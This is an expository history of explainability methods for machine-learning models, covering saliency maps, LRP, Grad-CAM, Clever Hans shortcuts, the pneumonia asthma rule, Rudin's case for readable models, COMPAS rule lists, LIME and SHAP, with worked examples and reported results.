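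The earlier work on single predictions had no practical result like this, in which someone used an explanation to improve a model. The result is weaker evidence that the pictures were accurate, because an inaccurate picture can still prompt a good idea. Zeiler and Fergus also reduced the error to 16.0% by enlarging three middle layers, in an experiment on layer sizes that didn't depend on the pictures.

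### Covering part of the photograph

A picture of one feature map does not explain the network's decision, which depends on many feature maps. To find out which parts of a photograph affected the decision, Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch at a time with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct category for each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball".

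In another photograph, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but the network's answer depended most on a wheel. In a third, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the answer depended on a dog. A designer who had seen only the feature maps would have been wrong about what both answers depended on.

Covering a patch is the same idea as hiding a feature in EXPLAIN and has the same weakness with redundant evidence, such as the two visible wheels of a car. A grey square also adds content of its own to the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that it might hide a flower well but would be a poor mask for a grey road or a koala's fur.

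### The gradient of a class score

A grey square requires one run of the network for every position. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only one run forwards and one backwards. They started from a model simple enough to read. If the score for a category *c* were a weighted sum of the pixels of an image *I*,

S<sub>c</sub>(I) = w · I + b,

the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but close to a particular image I<sub>0</sub> a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as the weights:

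w = ∂S<sub>c</sub>/∂I at I = I<sub>0</sub>.

Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and used the largest of the three as the pixel's brightness in the map. They acknowledged that Baehrens and colleagues, who had kept the signs, had used a similar technique.

To test the maps, Simonyan and colleagues used them to find objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, used a standard program to divide the rest by colour, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. In the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, this method had an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but its training images had the objects' positions marked. Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from category labels, so the result shows that its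 gradients contain a good deal of information about where objects are. It doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because a network that recognised boats by the water around them would do badly on this test even if its maps were accurate.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient. The two differ only at rectification, where a program working backwards has to decide which values to let through. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a variant that gives sharper pictures, guided backpropagation, which applies both conditions:

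| Method | Lets a backward value through a unit if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit's input was positive on the way up |
| Deconvnet | the backward value is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) likewise concludes that methods in this family differ mainly in the rule they use to pass values back through the layers. Small changes to this rule can make a picture much clearer without necessarily making it more accurate.

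### Sharing out the score

Bach and colleagues objected that a gradient explains the wrong thing, because they wanted to know how much each pixel had contributed to the score the image actually received. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation or LRP, treats the score as a fixed quantity and passes it back through the network without creating or losing any. If f(x) is the score and R is the "relevance" of a unit, then in every layer

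Σ R = f(x).

A unit *k* passes its relevance to the units below it in proportion to what each of them sent up:

relevance passed from *k* to *i* = R<sub>k</sub> · a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ik</sub> / Σ<sub>h</sub> a<sub>h</sub>w<sub>hk</sub>,

where a<sub>i</sub> is the output of unit *i* and w<sub>ik</sub> is the weight of its connection to *k*. The sum covers all the units that feed into *k*.

Take an invented network with two inputs, which have the values 2 and 1. Hidden unit A multiplies them by 1 and 2 and gets 2 + 2 = 4. Hidden unit B multiplies them by 3 and −2 and gets 6 − 2 = 4. The output is A plus half of B, or 4 + 2 = 6. LRP then works backwards:

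1. The output has a relevance of 6. It received 4 from A and 2 from B, so A gets 4 and B gets 2.
2. A received equal amounts from the two inputs, so it passes 2 to each.
3. B's total of 4 consisted of 6 from the first input and −2 from the second. It passes 2 × 6/4 = 3 to the first and 2 × (−2)/4 = −1 to the second.
4. The first input ends up with 2 + 3 = 5 and the second with 2 − 1 = 1. These add up to 6, the score.

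The gradients are 2.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. Multiplying each by the input's value gives 5 and 1 again, and the results match in any rectified network without added constants if LRP uses its basic formula. LRP is therefore closer to the gradient than Bach and colleagues' objection might suggest, though their other formulas give different results.

The conservation rule resembles the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, but without Shapley's other axioms it allows many ways of dividing the score among the inputs. Bach and colleagues considered some of these meaningless, such as a rule that always gives every input the same sign as the score. They presented LRP as a set of constraints and left the exact formula to the user. The formula must avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, and the usual remedy absorbs some of the relevance. Two users could get visibly different explanations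 of the same decision, because on photographs a weak version of this remedy gave fine-grained maps with a lot of negative relevance, while a strong version gave coarser maps with little negative relevance.

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on handwritten digits by flipping pixels between black and white and watching how the network's prediction changed. Starting with the most relevant pixels made the prediction for the correct digit fall quickly, and 3s turned into 8s. Starting with pixels whose relevance was close to zero had much less effect. This test measures faithfulness more directly than checking whether a heatmap locates the object, because it depends on how the network responds. It also allows for evidence outside the object, such as the blank space at the top of a 4, which had high relevance because a line there would make the digit a 9.

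### Grad-CAM

A good map should also depend on the category it explains. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) solved this by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer's feature maps are small, 14 by 14 values in the networks used in the paper, but each one responds to something fairly specific, such as part of an object, and still shows where it is in the image.

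If A<sup>k</sup> is the *k*th feature map, *Z* the number of positions in it and y<sup>c</sup> the score for category *c*, Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the score over all positions:

α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂y<sup>c</sup>/∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>.

It then adds up the weighted maps and changes negative totals to zero:

heatmap<sup>c</sup> = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>A<sup>k</sup>).

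Suppose there are only two feature maps, one for cats' faces and one for dogs' faces, and their weights for "cat" are 0.4 and −0.3. At the cat's face the maps have the values 5 and 0, so the heatmap's value there is 2. At the dog's face they have the values 0 and 5, which gives −1.5, so the heatmap shows 0. The program stretches the heatmap to the size of the photograph, where it looks like a soft blob. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

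They then tested the maps on people, which few inventors of such methods had done. They chose photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a map for one of the two, and asked 43 workers on Mechanical Turk which object the map showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the Guided Grad-CAM maps were still far from clear.

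The second experiment tested trust. Selvaraju and colleagues compared AlexNet with VGG-16, a deeper and more accurate network, using photographs that both had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the older method, guided backpropagation. Workers therefore tended to favour the better network with either method, though slightly more with Guided Grad-CAM. The experiment didn't test whether they would notice a network that was right for a bad reason.

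To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with the results of covering patches of 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that their maps were more faithful than those of all existing methods. All the correlations are low, however, so the maps and the patch results often differed on which parts of a photograph mattered.

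A small case study shows how a developer might use the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82% of the test images correctly. The heatmaps were bright over faces and hair, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, keeping each class the same size, and the retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set.

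### Judging a picture by eye

By 2016, an explanation in this area of research usually meant a picture made for the person who had built or chosen the network. MYCIN had printed a rule that a doctor could dispute, and the Ljubljana group's charts had named the features, but a heatmap shows where in the image the evidence is without showing what it is. If a dog's face is bright on the heatmap, the network could be responding to the fur, the ears or the arrangement of the eyes, and the viewer has to guess which.

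The tests described so far were exceptions. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), the people who invented a visualisation method typically interpreted its results by eye. Bach and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap other than by looking at it, and offered their pixel-flipping test as a starting point. Looking is unreliable because viewers already expect the dog in an image to be the reason for the answer "dog", so a heatmap that highlights the dog seems right whether or not the network used it. Researchers later found that some heatmaps hardly depend on the trained model.

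### Clever Hans

The best-known success of heatmaps came when one looked wrong and revealed that a model was relying on an accidental cue in its training data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the term now also covers models that rely on such cues.

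Largely the same team had first reported the case in 2015, in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues). They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The older type, a Fisher vector classifier, summarises the statistics of many small patches and passes them to a support vector machine. The neural network was much better overall, but the two were almost equal for horses. Their average precision for horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks the correct images above the others, was 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

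LRP's map for the neural network was bright over the horse and rider, while its map for the Fisher vector classifier was brightest in the bottom left corner. The researchers found a small line of text there naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that category. Nobody had noticed it in the almost ten years the photographs had been in use. Measuring accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the tags too.

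Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures and confirmed what the heatmap had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" and hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, but the edits are the strongest evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, and they don't depend on LRP being accurate.

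They found a similar surprise in a network that had learned to play a pinball video game better than human players. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the corresponding games and saw that the network kept scoring by nudging the table, which would soon end the game on a real machine.

Finding such problems required someone to look through heatmaps one at a time. To reduce this work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks a category's heatmaps to the same size, automatically groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person. In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other surroundings of riding, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide photographs.

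SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was using padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square images, and for aeroplanes it was usually a plain blue continuation of the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they examined heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

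## 2015 to 2019: a pneumonia model and the argument for readable models

A heatmap helped researchers find the source tags, an accidental cue in the horse photographs. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh had found a more dangerous cue in hospital records. They could see it without an explanation method because one of their models was a set of written rules.

### The asthma rule

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, they trained a rule-learning program on data from 9,847 hospital patients and tested it on 4,352 others. One rule classed patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and had a blood oxygen level above a certain threshold.

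Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the rules were safe. When the program treated all errors alike, its predictions were about 90% accurate, but it classified 99% of the patients as low-risk, and about 10% of those patients died. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. When Ambrosino and colleagues penalized a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, the program met that target and classified 35% of the patients as low-risk.

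According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program also learned from one of the project's data sets that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a doctor who followed the rule and sent these patients home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk. Ambrosino and colleagues had pointed out the underlying weakness, which was that all their data came from people in hospital, so they had to assume that patients who did well there would do equally well at home.

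The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. On one data set, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the data that Ambrosino and colleagues used, the gap was only about 0.02. The project nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for patients.

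The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in a network, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known. The logistic regression model contained the same error about asthma, but the researchers only had to change one weight to correct it.

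Members of the project also argued for accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network was the best of 11 models on a second set of patients. They argued that even small improvements in prediction were worth pursuing for a disease with about 4.1 million cases a year in the United States. Caruana co-wrote both this paper and the 2015 one, which was an attempt to build an accurate model that doctors could also check.

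### Curves that doctors can edit

The model that Caruana and colleagues used, called GA<sup>2</sup>M, is an additive model with extra terms for selected pairs of features, which let it represent interactions:

log-odds of death = b + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>).

A reader can plot each pair term as a coloured grid, with one feature along each side. The training program keeps the number of grids small:

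1. It fits the best model it can using only single-feature curves.
2. It examines the errors that remain and ranks all possible pairs by how much they would help.
3. It adds the highest-ranked pairs, and tests on held-out data to decide how many to keep.

The pneumonia data had 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The program kept 10 of them, which made 56 terms in all.

Each term raises or lowers a patient's risk score. About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to a starting score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point. If the patient's other terms cancel out, the score becomes −1.2, and the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e<sup>1.2</sup>), or about 23%.

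The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average score. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had a gap between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database recorded every normal or missing value as 0.

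They tested the method on the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the earlier study, with the same division into training and test sets. They also tested it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
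| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The model with pairs was about as accurate as the best of the other models on both problems. The differences were small, and the comparison did not include a recent neural network.

These scores can't show whether an edited model is safer. Patients with asthma in the test set had also received intensive care, so correcting the asthma term would probably slightly lower the measured accuracy. Caruana (2017) made a similar point in a keynote talk, saying that an imaginary model with an AUC of 0.95 would still be unsafe to use until an expert had understood and edited it. The expert has to supply knowledge that the data lack, such as how well people with asthma would do at home. An expert is also more likely to question a surprising curve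 than a wrong one that looks reasonable.

The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the predicted risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the four largest terms all counted previous stays in hospital. This is a local explanation, like those of the Ljubljana group, but it is faithful to the model because its numbers are the ones the model uses to calculate the risk. The numbers do not show causes. Caruana and colleagues warned that a curve can change when someone adds or removes a related feature and retrains the model. They judged the graphs' usefulness from their own interpretations and did not run an experiment with doctors.

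### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

By 2018 many researchers were working on post hoc explanations, including the popular methods LIME and SHAP. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this was the wrong approach in medicine, criminal justice and other areas where a bad decision can ruin someone's life. The core of the argument is:

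1. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model.
2. For tables of meaningful features, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box.
3. In a high-stakes decision, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
4. People should therefore use readable models for such decisions.

The argument for the claim about faithfulness is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. TREPAN's trees had the same weakness. Even a surrogate model that always gives the right answer may use different features from the original.

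This argument works best against surrogate models meant to stand in for the whole black box. A narrower statement, such as "this applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", can be true without being complete. Rudin answers that an incomplete explanation may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so they don't explain the choice between the two labels.

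Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, though she argues only that it isn't inevitable. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA's 2016 call for research proposals, which shows more explainable methods as less accurate, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

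She also suggests why accurate readable models might be common. When data is limited, many different models can often predict about equally well. These models are known as the Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that a suitable model exists for any particular problem. Even if one exists, it might be very hard to find.

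### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 items of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, were biased against black people. Among people who were not charged with another crime within two years, black people had received a medium or high score more often than white people. Among those who were charged again, white people had received a low score more often than black people.

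ProPublica also fitted a simple linear model to the scores. Race mattered in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. A group of criminologists published a rejoinder the same year, and Rudin thinks the main flaw they identified was probably this inference. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so race could matter in a linear approximation because it compensates for a poor fit to age. For Rudin, this shows how an explanation can mislead people about a black box.

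Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, with Rudin as one of the authors, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a readable model could do as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced lists such as this one:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
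- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases to be worth adding. The program builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best result that any continuation could achieve, and it drops the list if that is no better than a result it already has. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is proven optimal for the training data and the conditions the program was given. C4.5 cannot guarantee this, because it chooses one test at a time and does not revise earlier choices.

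The rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy across ten test sets, and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight standard methods, including random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. A list with only two rules, based on age and prior offences, did about as well.

This is good evidence that complexity brought no benefit on these data, but none of the models predicted very well. About 46% of the people were charged again, so always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time. Complexity adds little when the features contain so little information about the outcome. COMPAS is also an odd example of the trade-off between accuracy and readability. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it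 is secret.

The rule lists did not use race, yet their error rates differed between black and white people in almost the same way as those of COMPAS. Black people in the data tended to be younger and to have longer criminal records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that COMPAS uses race. This doesn't mean COMPAS is fair, though, because a person wrongly labelled as dangerous suffers the same harm whichever features caused the error. Angelino and colleagues said they did not know whether their own lists were fair, only that people could debate this more easily when they could see the rules.

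Publishing the rules has other advantages for a court. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge reading a three-rule list could see what was missing. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If people have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### The FICO challenge

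In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in explainable machine learning. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that the readable models and the explained black boxes performed equally well.

This is a useful test because the organisers had not expected a readable model to compete. But Rudin was involved in the FICO entry, the rule lists and the work on the electrical grid, so her main examples come largely from one group of collaborators with a strong interest in the result. The pneumonia study supports her from outside that group. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), an earlier study of the same patients, also partly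 supports her, since it found that the error rates of eight methods were all within 1% of one another. However, the neural networks had a large advantage on the project's other data set, so readable models don't always match more complex ones.

### Images and language

All these successes involve tables whose columns have a clear meaning, and Rudin accepts that deep networks are far more accurate on images. Her solution is to make the networks more readable. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it has stored. The similarities add up to the score for each species, so the comparison is part of the decision rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks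 were about as accurate as the original networks without the added layer.

However, they are less readable than a rule list. A viewer can see that the network matched one throat to another, but can't tell whether colour, texture or lighting mattered most, because an ordinary neural network still calculates the similarity.

Rudin does not offer a similar model for language. Bau recalls that researchers were already reporting in the late 1990s that decision trees, a readable method, did worse on language than simple statistics of word sequences. Rudin's argument therefore does not cover language, a large area where people who want the most accurate system still have to study a black box.

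### Costs, secrets and readers

Readable models can take a lot of work to build. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what "readable" means for it and choose suitable features, and finding the best short model is a hard computational problem. In one set of runs by Angelino and colleagues, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0025, which allows longer lists, increased the running time from 70 seconds to about 27 minutes. Rudin mentions a doctor who spent months trying to create a simple scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped. She argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or a court. Her argument is convincing for a tool that thousands of people will use, but many organisations do not have anyone with the right training.

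Rudin found the commercial obstacle harder to address. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but few customers would pay for a three-rule list they could remember. She proposed banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Developers could receive a single payment for a model and then release it to the public. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate readable methods were on the same problem. Rudin admitted that governments could discourage companies from useful work if they applied the ban too widely.

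Some companies argue that keeping a model secret stops people from gaming its scores. Rudin responds that a good score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has also become a safer borrower. This argument works better for features such as debt than for those people can fake on a form.

Some rule-based models are too long to follow, as C4.5's largest tree was. The rule sets in the 1997 pneumonia study had between 90 and 427 rules. A doctor could find and remove the asthma rule without understanding the rest, but could hardly have predicted what the whole set would do. Rudin recommends short models partly because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, agree with her that accuracy and explainability are not inherently incompatible. But they reject a sharp division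 between black boxes and transparent models, because understanding also depends on what the reader already knows. A page of additive curves may be clear to a statistician but not to a defendant. By 2018 researchers had begun running experiments to test whether simpler models helped the people who used them.

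## 2016 and 2017: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post hoc methods, came from the University of Washington in 2016 and 2017. Like the Ljubljana group's methods, they explain single predictions of any classifier. Their inventors released them as software, so people could use them without programming the algorithms.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made trust the main purpose of explanation. They argued that people won't use a model they don't trust, and distinguished between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Accuracy on test data was a poor guide to that second kind of trust, as it had been for the horse photographs with source tags. Unlike the Ljubljana group, they ran experiments to test whether explanations helped people decide which models to trust.

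### A simple copy near one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Like TREPAN, it fits a surrogate model, but the surrogate only has to be accurate near the case being explained. It uses features that people can understand, even if the original model uses others. These features are the words in a text or the "superpixels" in a photograph, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

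To explain a model's prediction for a case *x*, LIME does the following:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of *x*, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches greyed out.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy *z* a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
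4. It selects at most *K* words or patches and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's predictions.

More formally, if *f* is the model, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where z′ is a list of 1s and 0s showing which words or patches the copy still has. The first term penalises disagreement with the model, especially close to *x*. The second, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than *K* features.

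Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "not good" a 20% chance of being positive. There are only four possible copies, with these invented predictions and weights:

| Words left | Model's prediction | Weight | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.75, subtracts 0.55 if "not" is present and adds 0.05 if "good" is present. LIME would therefore report that "not" counts heavily against the review and that "good" hardly matters. A sum can't express that "not" reverses the meaning of "good", so the surrogate is slightly wrong even about the review itself. If all four copies were weighted equally, the numbers would be −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", and "good" would seem three times as important.

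Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception network, which classifies images, took about ten minutes. To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, which selects a few cases whose explanations cover as many of the important features as possible with little repetition.

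### Newsgroups, huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any case, and LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues found fewer. This test had a known right answer, unlike most tests of heatmaps, but such small models are easier to approximate than the models people need explained.

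Their next tests used posts about Christianity and atheism from online discussion groups. A support vector machine told the two apart with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, reached 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the posts, so anyone comparing accuracy on the posts alone would have chosen the worse classifier.

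Workers on Mechanical Turk who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the better one. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words in the explanations that the worse classifier should ignore. They removed about 200 words over three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

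For the most famous test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

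| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations succeeded here by lowering trust, so the aim was to help people trust only the right models. The change is large, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Relying on snow is also an easy fault for LIME to show, because snow fills whole patches of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that covering patches could not explain a model that labelled every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

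### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, set out to extend the Ljubljana group's use of the Shapley value. A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they called the result SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They had noticed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form:

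g(z′) = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub>z′<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>z′<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>M</sub>z′<sub>M</sub>.

Each z′ is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is missing, φ<sub>0</sub> is a starting value, and each other φ is one feature's contribution. The six methods were LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, three methods that already used Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through a neural network.

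Lundberg and Lee then listed three properties that they wanted such an explanation to have:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** a missing feature contributes nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, its contribution does not fall.

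They proved that only one explanation of this form has all three properties, and that its contributions are the Shapley values. In the review example, the Shapley values are −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good". These match the equally weighted fit, but with more words they generally would not. Adding them to 0.50, the prediction with no words, gives exactly 0.20, the model's prediction for the review. LIME's surrogate gives 0.25, so it lacks local accuracy.

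Most of this mathematics was old. Local accuracy is Shapley's efficiency axiom under another name, and Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that similar axioms single out the Shapley value. What Lundberg and Lee added was the connection to methods that had seemed unrelated, including LIME, whose weights its inventors had chosen by judgement. They showed that LIME's own procedure produces Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and a copy with *s* of the *M* features present has the weight

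π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of different groups of *s* features. With four features, a copy with one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy with two gets 1/8. The copies with all features and with none get infinite weight, which forces the explanation to be exact for both. These weights are not local in LIME's sense, because a copy with almost everything removed counts as much as one that is almost intact.

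The resulting algorithm, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the contributions together. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments on decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than the Ljubljana group's sampling method to reach similar accuracy. They also designed a chart in which red bars show contributions that raise the prediction from the starting value and blue bars show those that lower it.

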